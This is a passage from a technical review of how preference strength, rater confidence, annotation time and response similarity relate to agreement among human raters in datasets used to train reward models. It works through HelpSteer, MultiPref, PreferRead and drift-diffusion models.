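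HelpSteer3 may contain a large-scale case of this. Its average preferences cluster near −2 and 2 in three of its four subsets, but near 0 in the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual raters, who came from a different vendor, Translated, may have been trained to answer more cautiously than those from Scale AI. Alternatively, they suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

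| Data | Vendor | Prompts from | Average preferences cluster near | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 |

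Neither explanation fits every row. Preferences on the code prompts cluster at −2 and 2, even though those prompts also came from ShareGPT. HelpSteer2 also used Scale AI, but its preferences cluster at 0. The vendor may have changed its training between the two projects, and code may produce bigger differences than conversation. These figures don't show whether a 2 from a multilingual rater means the same as a 2 from a general one.

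The usual remedy is to standardise within rater, which means judging each answer against the same person's other answers. Suppose one MultiPref rater marks 90% of preferences as clear and another marks only 20%. The first rater's "clear" carries little information, while the second's is probably meaningful.

A percentile captures this. An answer's percentile is the share of the rater's answers that are weaker, plus half the share that are equal. "Clear" is at the 55th percentile for the first rater (10% + 45%) and the 90th for the second (80% + 10%). The alternative is a z-score, which subtracts the rater's mean strength and divides by the rater's standard deviation. With slight coded as 0 and clear as 1, "clear" has a z-score of 0.33 for the first rater and 2.0 for the second.

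It's important to make this adjustment only to the size of the preference, not its direction. A rater's signed scores might average 1.2 because the second response happened to be better in most of the pairs they saw. Subtracting that average would turn a score of 1, a preference for the second response, into −0.2, a preference for the first.

Kaufmann and colleagues use the slight and clear labels in MultiPref to rank a judgment only against others by the same rater, as they do with response times. They drop this restriction for agreement, since the number of raters who agree is a property of the pair and not of any one person.

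Standardising assumes that everyone saw a similar mix of pairs. A rater who got only easy pairs has good reason to say "much better" every time, and standardising would remove that information. Standardising the multilingual subset of HelpSteer3 separately would also remove information if the gaps there really were smaller.

Standardising scores by rater also takes a fair number of judgments per person. More than 6,400 raters worked on HelpSteer3, with an average of about 19 released judgments each. Outsiders apparently can't standardise these data by rater anyway, because NVIDIA describes each released judgment as a score with a short written reason and mentions no rater identifier.

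### Averaged strength already contains the votes

There are two ways to average several raters' preference strengths for a pair, and they measure different things. One is to average the signed scores and then take the absolute value. The other is to take the absolute value of each score and then average.

| Pair | Scores from four raters | Size of the average | Average of the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
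| Near-tie | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divided opinion | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Clear winner | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The average preference can be close to zero either because raters saw a near-tie or because they disagreed strongly. Its size is the right number for estimating how far raters as a group lean towards one response, and HelpSteer's overall preference label is a version of it, but it is a poor measure of how strongly individual raters felt.

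The size of the average score also can't be used to test whether stronger preferences go with more agreement, since any vote for the other response pulls it towards zero. Suppose three raters pick at random from HelpSteer's six options. The size of their average score is 2.0 on average when all three prefer the same response, but 0.69 when they split two to one. Plotting agreement against this number would therefore show a strong relationship even though the votes are random. Averaging the sizes of the individual scores avoids this problem, because random votes then give 2.0 on average whether or not the raters agree.

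### The leave-one-rater-out audit of HelpSteer3

Another way to avoid the overlap is to measure strength with some raters and agreement with a different one. Khorasani and colleagues did this with HelpSteer3 in an appendix to their work on using stated strength in training. For each pair with at least three judgments, they held out each rater's vote in turn. They used only the cases where the remaining raters all preferred the same response, and recorded the size of those raters' average score and whether the held-out rater preferred that response too.

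For scores of 1, 2 and 3, holding out the 1 gives a strength of 2.5, holding out the 2 gives 2.0, and holding out the 3 gives 1.5. The held-out rater agrees in all three cases, so this pair contributes three agreements.

The researchers divided the prompts at random into a training set of 19,816, a development set of 2,476 and a test set of the same size, which they left unexamined. They fixed the boundaries between low, middle and high strength in advance, along with the results that would count as success. The development set held 2,559 pairs, of which 2,467 supplied 7,165 held-out votes:

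| Strength among remaining raters | Held-out votes | Held-out rater agreed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% | 95.65 to 96.95 |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100.00% | 99.79 to 100.00 |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100.00% | 99.81 to 100.00 |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the high group than in the low group (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). Khorasani and colleagues also averaged strength and agreement within each pair, then correlated the averages across pairs. The correlation was 0.2855, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the strengths produced one that high. Results were similar on the training set, where 57,566 held-out votes gave a correlation of 0.3027 and a difference of 4.20 points.

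These figures cover only cases where the remaining raters all preferred the same response, which leaves out much of the disagreement. If four raters split two against two, holding out any one of them leaves a two-to-one split, so the pair never enters the audit. If three raters split two to one, the pair enters only when the dissenter is held out, so it contributes one vote, while a unanimous pair contributes three.

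Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge this condition and warn that the 100% figures don't mean that raters always agreed. They add that the audit can't show whether the scale's steps are equally spaced, or whether a strong preference reflects a large gap or only one that is large relative to the noise.

A more basic problem is that the way HelpSteer3 was cleaned guarantees 100% agreement in the middle and high groups. According to its documentation, the dataset went through the same cleaning as HelpSteer2, which keeps only the three closest scores on each pair and drops the pair if they span more than two points. The scale has no zero, so −1 and 1 are the only scores on opposite sides that are close enough to be kept together. A dissenting vote can therefore remain only if all three raters said "slightly better", and any disagreement with a stronger preference has been removed.

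The audit's numbers confirm this. An agreement rate of 96.35% among 3,236 votes means 118 disagreements. If each disagreement comes from a pair scored 1, 1 and −1 (or the reverse), those 118 pairs supply one held-out vote each, and the other 2,349 supply three each. The total is then 118 + 7,047 = 7,165, exactly as reported.

Random clicking would produce the same pattern. If three raters chose among the six options at random and the same rule removed pairs whose ratings spanned more than two points, agreement would be 90% in the low group and 100% in the other two. The correlation across pairs would be about 0.56, higher than in the real data. The shuffling test doesn't rule this out because it assumes that any pair could have had any strength, which the cleaning rule makes false for pairs with a dissenter.

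Khorasani and colleagues also compared the individual votes with the overall label. Agreement was 100% at every strength, but they rightly set this result aside because the label is made from those votes. The cleaning rule would have guaranteed full agreement anyway, since any surviving set of three votes with a dissenter averages to 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to a tie.

So the audit doesn't establish that stronger preferences in HelpSteer3 are easier to reproduce. They may well be, but testing this would require the votes from before the cleaning, and NVIDIA releases at most three judgments per pair. The audit's design would work on any dataset that keeps all its votes.

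### Asking the same person again

A repeat judgment needs no second rater. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. The 75 comparisons that ten of them judged again after three days divide by the strength they first reported:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
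|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Overall | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The two strength groups add up to 75, so nobody's first answer was a tie, though some second answers may have been.

Each person is compared only with themselves, so disagreement between people can't explain these mismatches. The likely causes are near-ties, inattention, and tastes or moods that changed over the three days. Near-ties were probably rarer here than in ordinary data, because the researchers had picked, for each person, the 15 pairs out of 100 that differed most in ways traceable to the personal facts. Even so, people repeated their slight preferences only a little more often than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random both times.

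If every pair in a group were equally hard and no rater switched to a tie, the Bradley–Terry formula would give gaps of about 0.9 for slight preferences and 1.7 for strong ones from these rates. That ratio is plausible for "slightly" and "much", though the numbers behind it are very rough.

The difference between the groups is 15.3 points, but with so few comparisons its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the comparisons are independent when they came from only ten people. The test modestly supports the idea that strong preferences are more stable. More surprisingly, people who had called one response much better failed to choose it again about a quarter of the time.

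The order of the responses in HelpSteer2 also hints that slight preferences are fragile. Raters preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Most of that gap comes from slight preferences, which favored the second response on 18.5% of pairs and the first on 14.8%. Slight preferences for the second response were therefore 25% more common than slight preferences for the first, while stronger preferences for the second were only about 6% more common.

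Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured whichever response they read last. If stronger models were the reason, the stronger preferences should have tilted toward the second response at least as much as the weaker ones. They tilted less, which fits better with raters favouring the last response they read when they see little difference between the two.

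### How well confidence predicts agreement

Chang and colleagues measured confidence directly. They used 150 pairs of transcripts. In each pair, an agent handled the same customer request twice, with instructions to perform at different levels on one criterion (friendliness, clarity, or solving the customer's problem). Six people with a background in software or computer science judged the pairs in two panels of three, with 75 pairs per panel. They chose the better transcript on the named criterion, which is a narrower task than choosing the better response overall.

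Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three raters were certain, and 0.270 on the 109 where at least one was not. For all 150 pairs it was 0.350.

The paper also reports how often every possible pair of raters within a panel agreed, and how often they agreed when both were certain. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate for the remaining cases:

| Raters | Agreed when both were certain | Agreed otherwise |
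|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, raters 1 and 2 | 28 of 33 (85%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| Panel 1, raters 1 and 3 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| Panel 1, raters 2 and 3 | 30 of 36 (83%) | 23 of 39 (59%) |
| Panel 2, raters 1 and 2 | 13 of 16 (81%) | 37 of 59 (63%) |
| Panel 2, raters 1 and 3 | 15 of 22 (68%) | 34 of 53 (64%) |
| Panel 2, raters 2 and 3 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| All | 137 of 176 (78%) | 167 of 274 (61%) |

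Agreement was higher in all six rows when both people were certain. Each row compares the same two people on different pairs of transcripts, so the gap can't be explained just by more confident raters being better raters. The first panel agreed more often overall and was more often certain, but combining the panels doesn't explain the gap either, because it is 16 points within each panel.

This is better evidence than the HelpSteer3 audit, since nobody had removed the dissenting votes. But the sample is small, and the 450 comparisons between raters overlap because each transcript pair appears in three of them.

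Raters also seem to have used the confidence scale differently. In the second panel, raters 2 and 3 were both certain on 37 of their 75 pairs, while raters 1 and 2 were both certain on only 16. Yet raters 2 and 3 had the lowest overall agreement of any two people in the study, at 56%. A "certain" from rater 2 or 3 probably meant less than a "certain" from rater 1. Strength ratings have the same problem, and confidence ratings need the same standardising within each rater.

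When both raters were certain, they chose opposite transcripts in 39 of 176 cases (22%). You would expect this rate if each rater independently picked the more popular transcript about 87% of the time, although the rating screen showed "certain" as 100.

Some of these disagreements may reflect differences of opinion. A criterion like friendliness leaves room for taste, and people can be quite sure of their own taste without being right about anyone else's. Many people also have firm views about when and how a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues found that raters of ordinary responses often disagreed about whether a model should have refused, and even about which of two refusals was better.

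Hidden gaps are another likely cause. The instructions suggested about a minute per pair and told raters they could usually skip the extra documents. In the telecom tasks, the median transcript had 48 messages, and the policy the agent had to follow was 3,715 words long. A rater could easily finish in a minute, feel certain, and never notice that the agent had broken a rule.

Low confidence is also an imperfect sign that a judgment is unreliable. When at least one of two raters was unsure, they agreed 61% of the time, above the 50% expected by chance, so many of these judgments contained some information. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping for training, though less useful than the others.

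### Strength and confidence on the same pairs

None of these studies compares reported strength with reported confidence on the same preference pairs. Chang and colleagues asked only about confidence, while the HelpSteer and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* analyses use only strength. Agreement was 17 points higher when raters said they were certain in one study, and 15 points higher when they chose "much better" in another. The similarity means little, because one figure is about different people judging transcripts and the other is about the same people judging answers to their own questions.

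A direct test would be fairly cheap. Several raters would judge each pair and report both how strong their preference is and how confident they are in it, and some would judge the pair again a few days later. The wording would have to define strength as the size of the difference if the rater's choice is right, so that raters express doubt only in their confidence answer. Half the raters should get the confidence question first, since people who answer two similar questions in a row may repeat their first answer.

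If the model with a separate noise level is roughly right, confidence should predict both repeat choices and agreement better than strength does. Pairs like the plug question, where raters report a large difference but low confidence, would deserve the closest look. If such pairs are rare, asking raters about either strength or confidence alone is probably enough.

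## Using annotation time and reading behaviour

Researchers can time raters without asking them an extra question. Psychologists' standard explanation for why hard choices take longer is the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence.

### The drift-diffusion model

Picture a rater who keeps a running tally while comparing responses A and B:

1. The tally starts at zero.
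2. It drifts upwards at an average rate v, which is the quality gap as the rater sees it. If B is better, v is negative and the tally drifts downwards.
3. Random noise pushes the tally around on the way, because some of what the rater notices points to the wrong response. By convention, the variance of this noise grows by one unit per unit of time.
4. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches a boundary at +a, or B when it reaches −a. The time this takes is the decision time.

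The boundary a represents the rater's caution, since a higher boundary means waiting for more evidence. Two formulas follow:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh(x) is S-shaped, close to x when x is small, and levels off at 1. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2av as the quality gap Δ, and it gives the probability of a correct choice if A is the better response.

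With a = 1 and v = 0.25, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%, and the mean time is 4 × tanh(0.25) = 0.98 units. Raising v to 1 increases the probability to 88% and reduces the mean time to 0.76 units. The last column of the table comes from a variance formula in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

| Drift v (a = 1) | Chooses the better response | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of the time |
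|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

So even in the ideal case, where people do nothing but decide, the standard deviation of their times on a single pair is almost as large as the mean. The mean times for the 62% and 88% pairs differ by only 0.31 standard deviations. This measure is Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

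### What time adds to choices

Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The mean score is P(A) − P(B), which works out to tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time gives

tanh(av) / [(a/v) × tanh(av)] = v/a

This result also has an intuitive explanation. When the rater decides, the tally is at a or −a, so its average is a times the mean score. Because the tally drifts at rate v, that average is also v times the mean time. Setting the two equal shows that the mean score divided by the mean time is v/a.

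Votes alone are enough to estimate only the product av. A cautious rater with a = 2 and v = 0.5 prefers the better response 88% of the time, and so does a hastier one with a = 1 and v = 1. But the cautious rater takes 3.05 units on average and the hastier one takes 0.76, so a and v can be estimated separately from votes and times together. The ratio stays at v/a whatever the noise level. If raters' caution stays the same, times could therefore distinguish a small gap with little noise from a large gap with a lot of noise, which votes can't do.

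How much time helps depends on which pairs you want to tell apart. The next table shows roughly how many judgments each of two pairs would need for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between them, using a test with a 5% false positive rate:

| Pairs to tell apart | Using votes only | Using times only |
|---|---|---|
| 62% and 88% choose the better response | 54 | 216 |
| 98.2% and 99.8% choose the better response | 880 | 64 |

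When nearly everyone picks the same response, more votes add little information, but people still decide faster as the gap between the responses grows. Among harder pairs, mean decision time barely changes with the gap, and votes are more useful. Decision time is therefore best for separating easy pairs from very easy ones, which limits its use for finding hard pairs.

In principle, annotation times can also separate near-ties from divided opinion. In the earlier example, where half the raters see a gap of +2 and half see −2, the mean time is 0.76, compared with 1 on a near-tie. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 190 raters on each pair, so with three or four raters it could only be detected as an average over many pairs.

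### Methods that learn from choices and times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the ratio to find a person's favourite option within a fixed time. For each question, they divide the average choice by the average response time, then fit a linear regression to these ratios to estimate how much the person values each feature of the options.

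They tested this using three datasets of people's choices and response times, including one about gambles over food. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and ran the tests on new choices and times simulated from it, so the test data followed the model by construction. In a separate test on synthetic data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak, in line with the sample sizes above.

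Sawarni and colleagues train reward models on existing data. Plugging an estimated mean time for each pair into the identity would carry any error in the estimate into the reward, so they add a correction to the training loss that cancels this error to first order. Small errors in the estimated time then have little effect on the reward.

All their times are simulated. For their most realistic test, they took images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of images generated from text prompts, treated an existing scoring model as the true reward, and simulated both the choices and the times. In another simulation, they raised the boundary a from 0.5 to 2.5, which makes votes more one-sided. The squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 for a reward model trained on choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 for one that also used times. At the highest boundary, using times halved the squared error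 but reduced the loss from picking worse options by only 18%.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) deals with anonymous raters who want different things. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = −1.5). With a = 1, A gets 53% of the votes, even though the average drift of −0.1 favours B. The simple ratio of mean choice to mean time also favours A, because it averages over both groups before dividing. Echenique and colleagues instead weight each vote by a function of its response time, which gives fast votes more influence. They prove that the weighted average recovers the average drift even if each rater votes only once, as long as all raters have the same boundary.

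Besides synthetic data, they used 13,793 real choices, with response times, from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with a target, the average of weights fitted to each person's choices. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was 0.998 with response times and between 0.993 and 0.994 without them. Using the times thus reduced the angle between the estimate and the target from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. That's a real improvement, but both estimates were close to the target, and the problem had only two features. The researchers also write that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, but MultiPref does.

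In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. Their real data came from 42 people who chose between gambles over food. For people unlike those in training, adding response times to 16 example choices raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, adding response times raised it by 2.4 percentage points.

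On synthetic data with simulated response times, the benefit was larger for unfamiliar people, but including the times lowered accuracy for people like those in training, from 93.6% to 87.8% in the simpler of their two networks. Their theory relies on averaging choices and times over many people with the same preferences before taking the ratio, because the ratio for a single choice is very noisy. They concede that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

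Kaufmann and colleagues assume less about how time relates to preference strength. They train the reward model so that, within each group of comparable judgments, faster choices get larger score differences. Only the order of the times matters, so one very long pause can't distort the training much. With simulated times, the method matched a standard reward model with 61% to 83% as much data. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the times, so it came from the times.

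None of these gains comes from data on people reading two language model responses, and the real annotation times in MultiPref did not work as a training signal.

### Why long text weakens the signal

The drift-diffusion model describes only the decision, but annotation time also includes reading the text and filling in the form. Psychologists usually treat everything except the decision as a fixed delay. Li and colleagues assume this delay is the same for every question a person answers. That's reasonable when the options are pictures of snacks, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that in language tasks the delay may depend on the text.

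PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking dataset, shows the size of the problem. The two responses together averaged 272 words, and raters spent roughly a minute and a half on them. The prompt and responses together ranged from 52 to 825 words, with a standard deviation of 225.

If raters take ten seconds to decide on a pair where 62% of them choose the better response, the model predicts they will take 7.8 seconds on a pair where 88% do. If people read at 0.3 seconds per word, differences in length alone would give the times a standard deviation of 68 seconds, about 30 times that 2.2-second difference.

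Even if every pair had the same length, reading time would still hide the signal. When reading takes up most of the annotation time, total times are nearly equal across pairs, so dividing the mean choice by the mean time adds little information beyond the votes.

Raters also don't read everything. In PreferRead, they spent at least 160 milliseconds on only 55% of the words in the responses, partly because people pass quickly over words like "the". They skipped more of the response they went on to reject, mostly near the end. This suggests people often decide partway through and stop reading, so the number of words on the screen is a poor guide to reading time.

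Annotation time can also include work other than reading and deciding. HelpSteer raters scored each response before stating a preference, and NVIDIA's dataset includes written reasons for the preferences. A 30-word reason takes 45 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. If the timer runs until the rater submits the whole form, a clear preference with a careful explanation will look like a hard decision. PreferRead also asked for a reason, but as a multiple-choice question after the rater had chosen.

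Fast answers can come from carelessness or from easy pairs, and very slow answers are also ambiguous. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), people scored individual responses rather than comparing them, taking about 150 seconds on average. Their scores differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. Many of these cases involved a rater who had given several responses the same score after only a brief look, or who had taken over 1,000 seconds and may have lost concentration. Disagreement in such data can therefore be high among both the fastest and the slowest judgments, and a linear correlation between time and disagreement would not show this pattern.

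### Cleaning annotation times

A sensible cleaning procedure has four steps, though none of them can tell a careless click from an easy choice.

1. Remove idle periods. This needs a record of activity during the task, such as scrolling, mouse movement or switching to another window. De Langis and colleagues did it word by word, by ignoring any stop of more than four seconds on a single word, as well as any under 160 milliseconds.
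2. Cap each rater's times. In the educational scoring study *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, the median time was 4.1 seconds but the longest was over 24 hours. The study replaced times above a rater's own 95th percentile with that percentile. A personal cap is fairer than a common one because the raters' medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.
3. Adjust for length. For each rater, estimate how the logarithm of time depends on the number of words in the prompt and responses, and keep the difference between the actual and expected values. If a rater normally takes 80 seconds on 300 words but takes 120, the ratio is 1.5, whatever the rater's usual speed.
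4. Standardise within rater, in the same way as for reported strength. The educational study then took the median of the three raters' standardised times as the measure for each item, so that one odd value would have little effect.

Capping annotation times at each rater's 95th percentile works badly when raters have made only a few judgments. Suppose a rater has ten recorded times, the longest 24 hours and the next longest 100 seconds. The usual formula interpolates between these two and sets the cap at about 13 hours. With so few judgments, it's better to also set a fixed maximum, or to use ranks as Kaufmann and colleagues do.

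Dividing time by word count is simpler than the third step but can mislead. Suppose a rater spends 20 seconds on every pair plus 0.2 seconds per word. A 50-word pair then takes 0.6 seconds per word and a 500-word pair takes 0.24, so the short pair looks much harder even though the rater treated both alike. If long responses are harder to compare, any adjustment for length also removes real difficulty from the measure.

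It is better to check very fast judgments than to delete them. If a rater is fast because the pairs are easy, their fast answers should match other raters' choices more often than their slow ones do. If the fast answers match only about half the time, the rater is probably clicking without reading.

### What PreferRead found about agreement

For PreferRead, 300 native English speakers recruited online judged 1,000 pairs of responses, with three judgments per pair. The pairs came from the "helpful" part of an existing dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the pairs and balanced the rest so that each person read an average of 300 to 350 words per pair. They randomised the order of the pairs and the side on which each response appeared.

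Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to two raters agreeing about 62% of the time.

The researchers compared pairs of raters who preferred the same response with pairs who didn't. Path length in the table is the number of moves between the prompt and the two responses. Focus overlap is the number of words both raters lingered on, divided by the number that at least one of them lingered on.

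| Measure | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | about 0.10 |
| Path length | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.14 |
| Words read | 58% | 57% | about 0.01 |
| Focus overlap | 0.16 | 0.13 | about 0.09 |

The effect size for path length uses the reported standard deviation of 0.97. The paper doesn't give standard deviations for the other measures, so their effect sizes are estimated from the test statistics, assuming the tests covered about 3,000 pairs of raters (three for each item).

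The differences in reading time and path length were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while the other two differences were not. But both significant differences are tiny. Raters who disagreed read 7% more slowly, or about six seconds longer over two responses of average length. Reading time has a correlation of about 0.05 with disagreement, and path length about 0.07. The tests also somewhat overstate the significance because they treat the comparisons as independent, although each rater appears in many of them.

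Raters returned to a section they had already left in 54% of trials, and this re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. Looping back and forth between the two responses, which occurred in 17.7% of the recorded reading paths, was more common among raters who disagreed. Both associations are weak, with correlations of about 0.06, assuming the tests again covered 3,000 pairs of raters.

De Langis and colleagues interpret a return to the text as a final check and looping as indecision. Some other results fit this interpretation. Raters re-read the response they ended up choosing in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. However, people may also tend to choose whatever they read last, in which case the final look would influence the decision rather than confirm it. Sending some raters back to a randomly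 selected response before they choose could help distinguish between the two explanations.

Re-reading was no more common when the two responses were similar, which is surprising if it reflects difficulty.

The researchers suggest that dataset builders could flag raters who repeatedly re-read as potentially unsure, and abnormally fast readers as potentially careless. These associations are too weak to justify discarding anyone's judgment. Re-reading in general was associated with more agreement, so looping would be a better warning sign.

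Mouse tracking may also change how people read. In the pilot study, seven of the 20 people who commented on it were negative, mostly because it slowed them down. Annotation times recorded without mouse tracking might therefore be either more or less informative than times recorded with it.

### A stronger link in short scoring decisions

Response time and disagreement were much more strongly related in the educational scoring study, which had no preference pairs. Three experts read a student's conversation with a chatbot about a maths problem and decided whether the student had met a given criterion. They were unanimous on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on the other 213. The correlation between disagreement and cleaned response time was 0.323. Split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones, compared with about 0.10 for reading time in PreferRead.

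Some of this gap comes from how the two studies measured the link. The educational study compared unanimous decisions with split ones. PreferRead compared pairs of raters, and when three raters split two to one, the two in the majority still count as an agreeing pair. Roughly a third of the agreeing pairs in PreferRead must come from these split items, which shrinks the difference. Correcting for this would raise the effect size for reading time to about 0.15.

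The educational study also took the median of three recorded times for each decision, which removes some noise. Doing the same in PreferRead might bring the figure to a little over 0.2.

The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the task. The experts applied seven criteria, each to 300 conversations, so they knew what to look for and typically needed only a few seconds. They would have spent a larger share of their time on borderline cases. PreferRead's raters each saw ten unrelated conversations and spent most of their time reading. The experts also agreed far more often, so the few decisions that split them were probably unusually hard.

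Another possible reason is that the educational study adjusted for each rater's usual speed, while PreferRead's comparison did not. People read at very different speeds, which could hide a stronger link between time and disagreement. PreferRead's data are public, so anyone could standardise the times within each rater and rerun the comparison. Ten judgments per person would make each adjustment rough, but with 300 people the average difference should still be clear.

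## Using the similarity of the two responses

Software can compare two responses in several ways, and each leaves out something that may matter to raters.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Distinct words found in both responses, divided by distinct words found in either | Paraphrases score low, and a changed digit counts no more than a changed "the" |
| Edit distance | Fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other | Moving a paragraph counts as a large change |
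| Embedding similarity | A model turns each response into a vector, a long list of numbers, and software takes the cosine of the angle between the two | Layout, and small conflicts of fact |
| Length difference | Gap in words or characters | Everything about the content |
| Same source | Whether one model wrote both | How much one model's answers vary |

BLEU and ROUGE-L, two scores from research on translation and summarisation, are versions of word overlap that also reward words in the same order.

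Embedding similarity looks like the best of these because it can recognise a paraphrase, but nearly all pairs of responses to the same prompt score towards the top of the scale because they share a topic. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared responses from 18 language models to 279 open-ended prompts. Average similarity was 0.90 when the same model wrote both responses and 0.82 when different models did, against about 0.1 for responses drawn at random across all the prompts. Most of the scale therefore separates topics, which doesn't help to sort preference pairs.

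The same researchers had people rate how similar the two responses in each of 90 pairs were in meaning and in form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with ratings of meaning, lower than BLEU's 0.538. Its correlation with ratings of form was only 0.140 and not statistically significant. Form ratings correlated more strongly with whether both responses used lists (0.590) and whether they were about the same length (0.412). The sample is small, and the researchers had edited some responses to vary their form, so ordinary pairs might give different figures. Still, length and formatting cause many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and embedding similarity reflects little of either.

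### Why similar responses might be harder to compare

Responses that share most of their content also share most of their strengths and faults, so the gap in quality between them should usually be small. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on this gap. In their example, people comparing imitations of the Mona Lisa would agree more readily about a good copy and a bad one than about two copies of similar quality.

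Their two summary pairs with 22 votes each fit the argument. Raters split 11–11 on the road-trip summaries, which have a word overlap of 0.55. Raters were unanimous on the summaries about the married man, which have an overlap of 0.33. But these are only two pairs, and the researchers chose them to illustrate low and high agreement.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives indirect evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people wrote a prompt and scored up to four models' answers from 1 to 100. The study standardised each score against the model's average and spread. Scores for two answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.50 when the answers came from two versions of a model, and at 0.27 when they came from two sizes.

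The difference between two standardised scores with correlation ρ has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.21 for two sizes and 1.00 for two versions, so the gaps between versions were typically about 17% smaller than those between sizes. However, the figure for versions comes from only two pairs of models. GPT-3.5's scores also correlated at about 0.4 with those of several unrelated models, so a shared style may matter as much as a shared origin.

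The other half of the argument, that small gaps lower agreement, has more support. Raters in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of long research reports, agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis covered only a strong, a middling and a weak system. Stiennon and colleagues also found low agreement when raters compared two samples from one model, which is consistent with this. But neither study measured how similar the texts were, and two very different reports can be equally good.

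### Why similar responses might be easier to compare

Research on choice has found the opposite effect when the gap stays fixed. In 1969, the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo published an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reproduces results for three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. People picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but 67% of the time when the shapes were less alike.

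In the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to score gaps of 1.73 and 0.71. Two independent raters would agree about 75% of the time on the similar shapes and 56% on the dissimilar ones, although the difference in area was the same. No model that gives each rectangle a single score can reproduce this, because the two equal rectangles would get the same score and so lose to the larger one equally often.

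He and Natenzon study a formula that allows for the effect:

P(A preferred) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

Here u is the value of an option, d is the distance between the two options, and F is an increasing function that turns the ratio into a probability. The distance has the same role as the noise level q in Khorasani and colleagues' model, but it varies with the pair rather than the prompt.

An old example from the statistician L. J. Savage gives the intuition. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't when the shopkeeper offers the same bicycle with a bell. But the child immediately chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without it.

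The economists Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a precise definition of the distance for options with several attributes. They divide the overall gap in value by the sum of the gaps on each attribute, ignoring their signs:

R = |U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|

U is an option's total value, xₖ and yₖ are the two options' levels of attribute k, and βₖ is that attribute's weight. R is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, and 0 when the two options' advantages cancel out.

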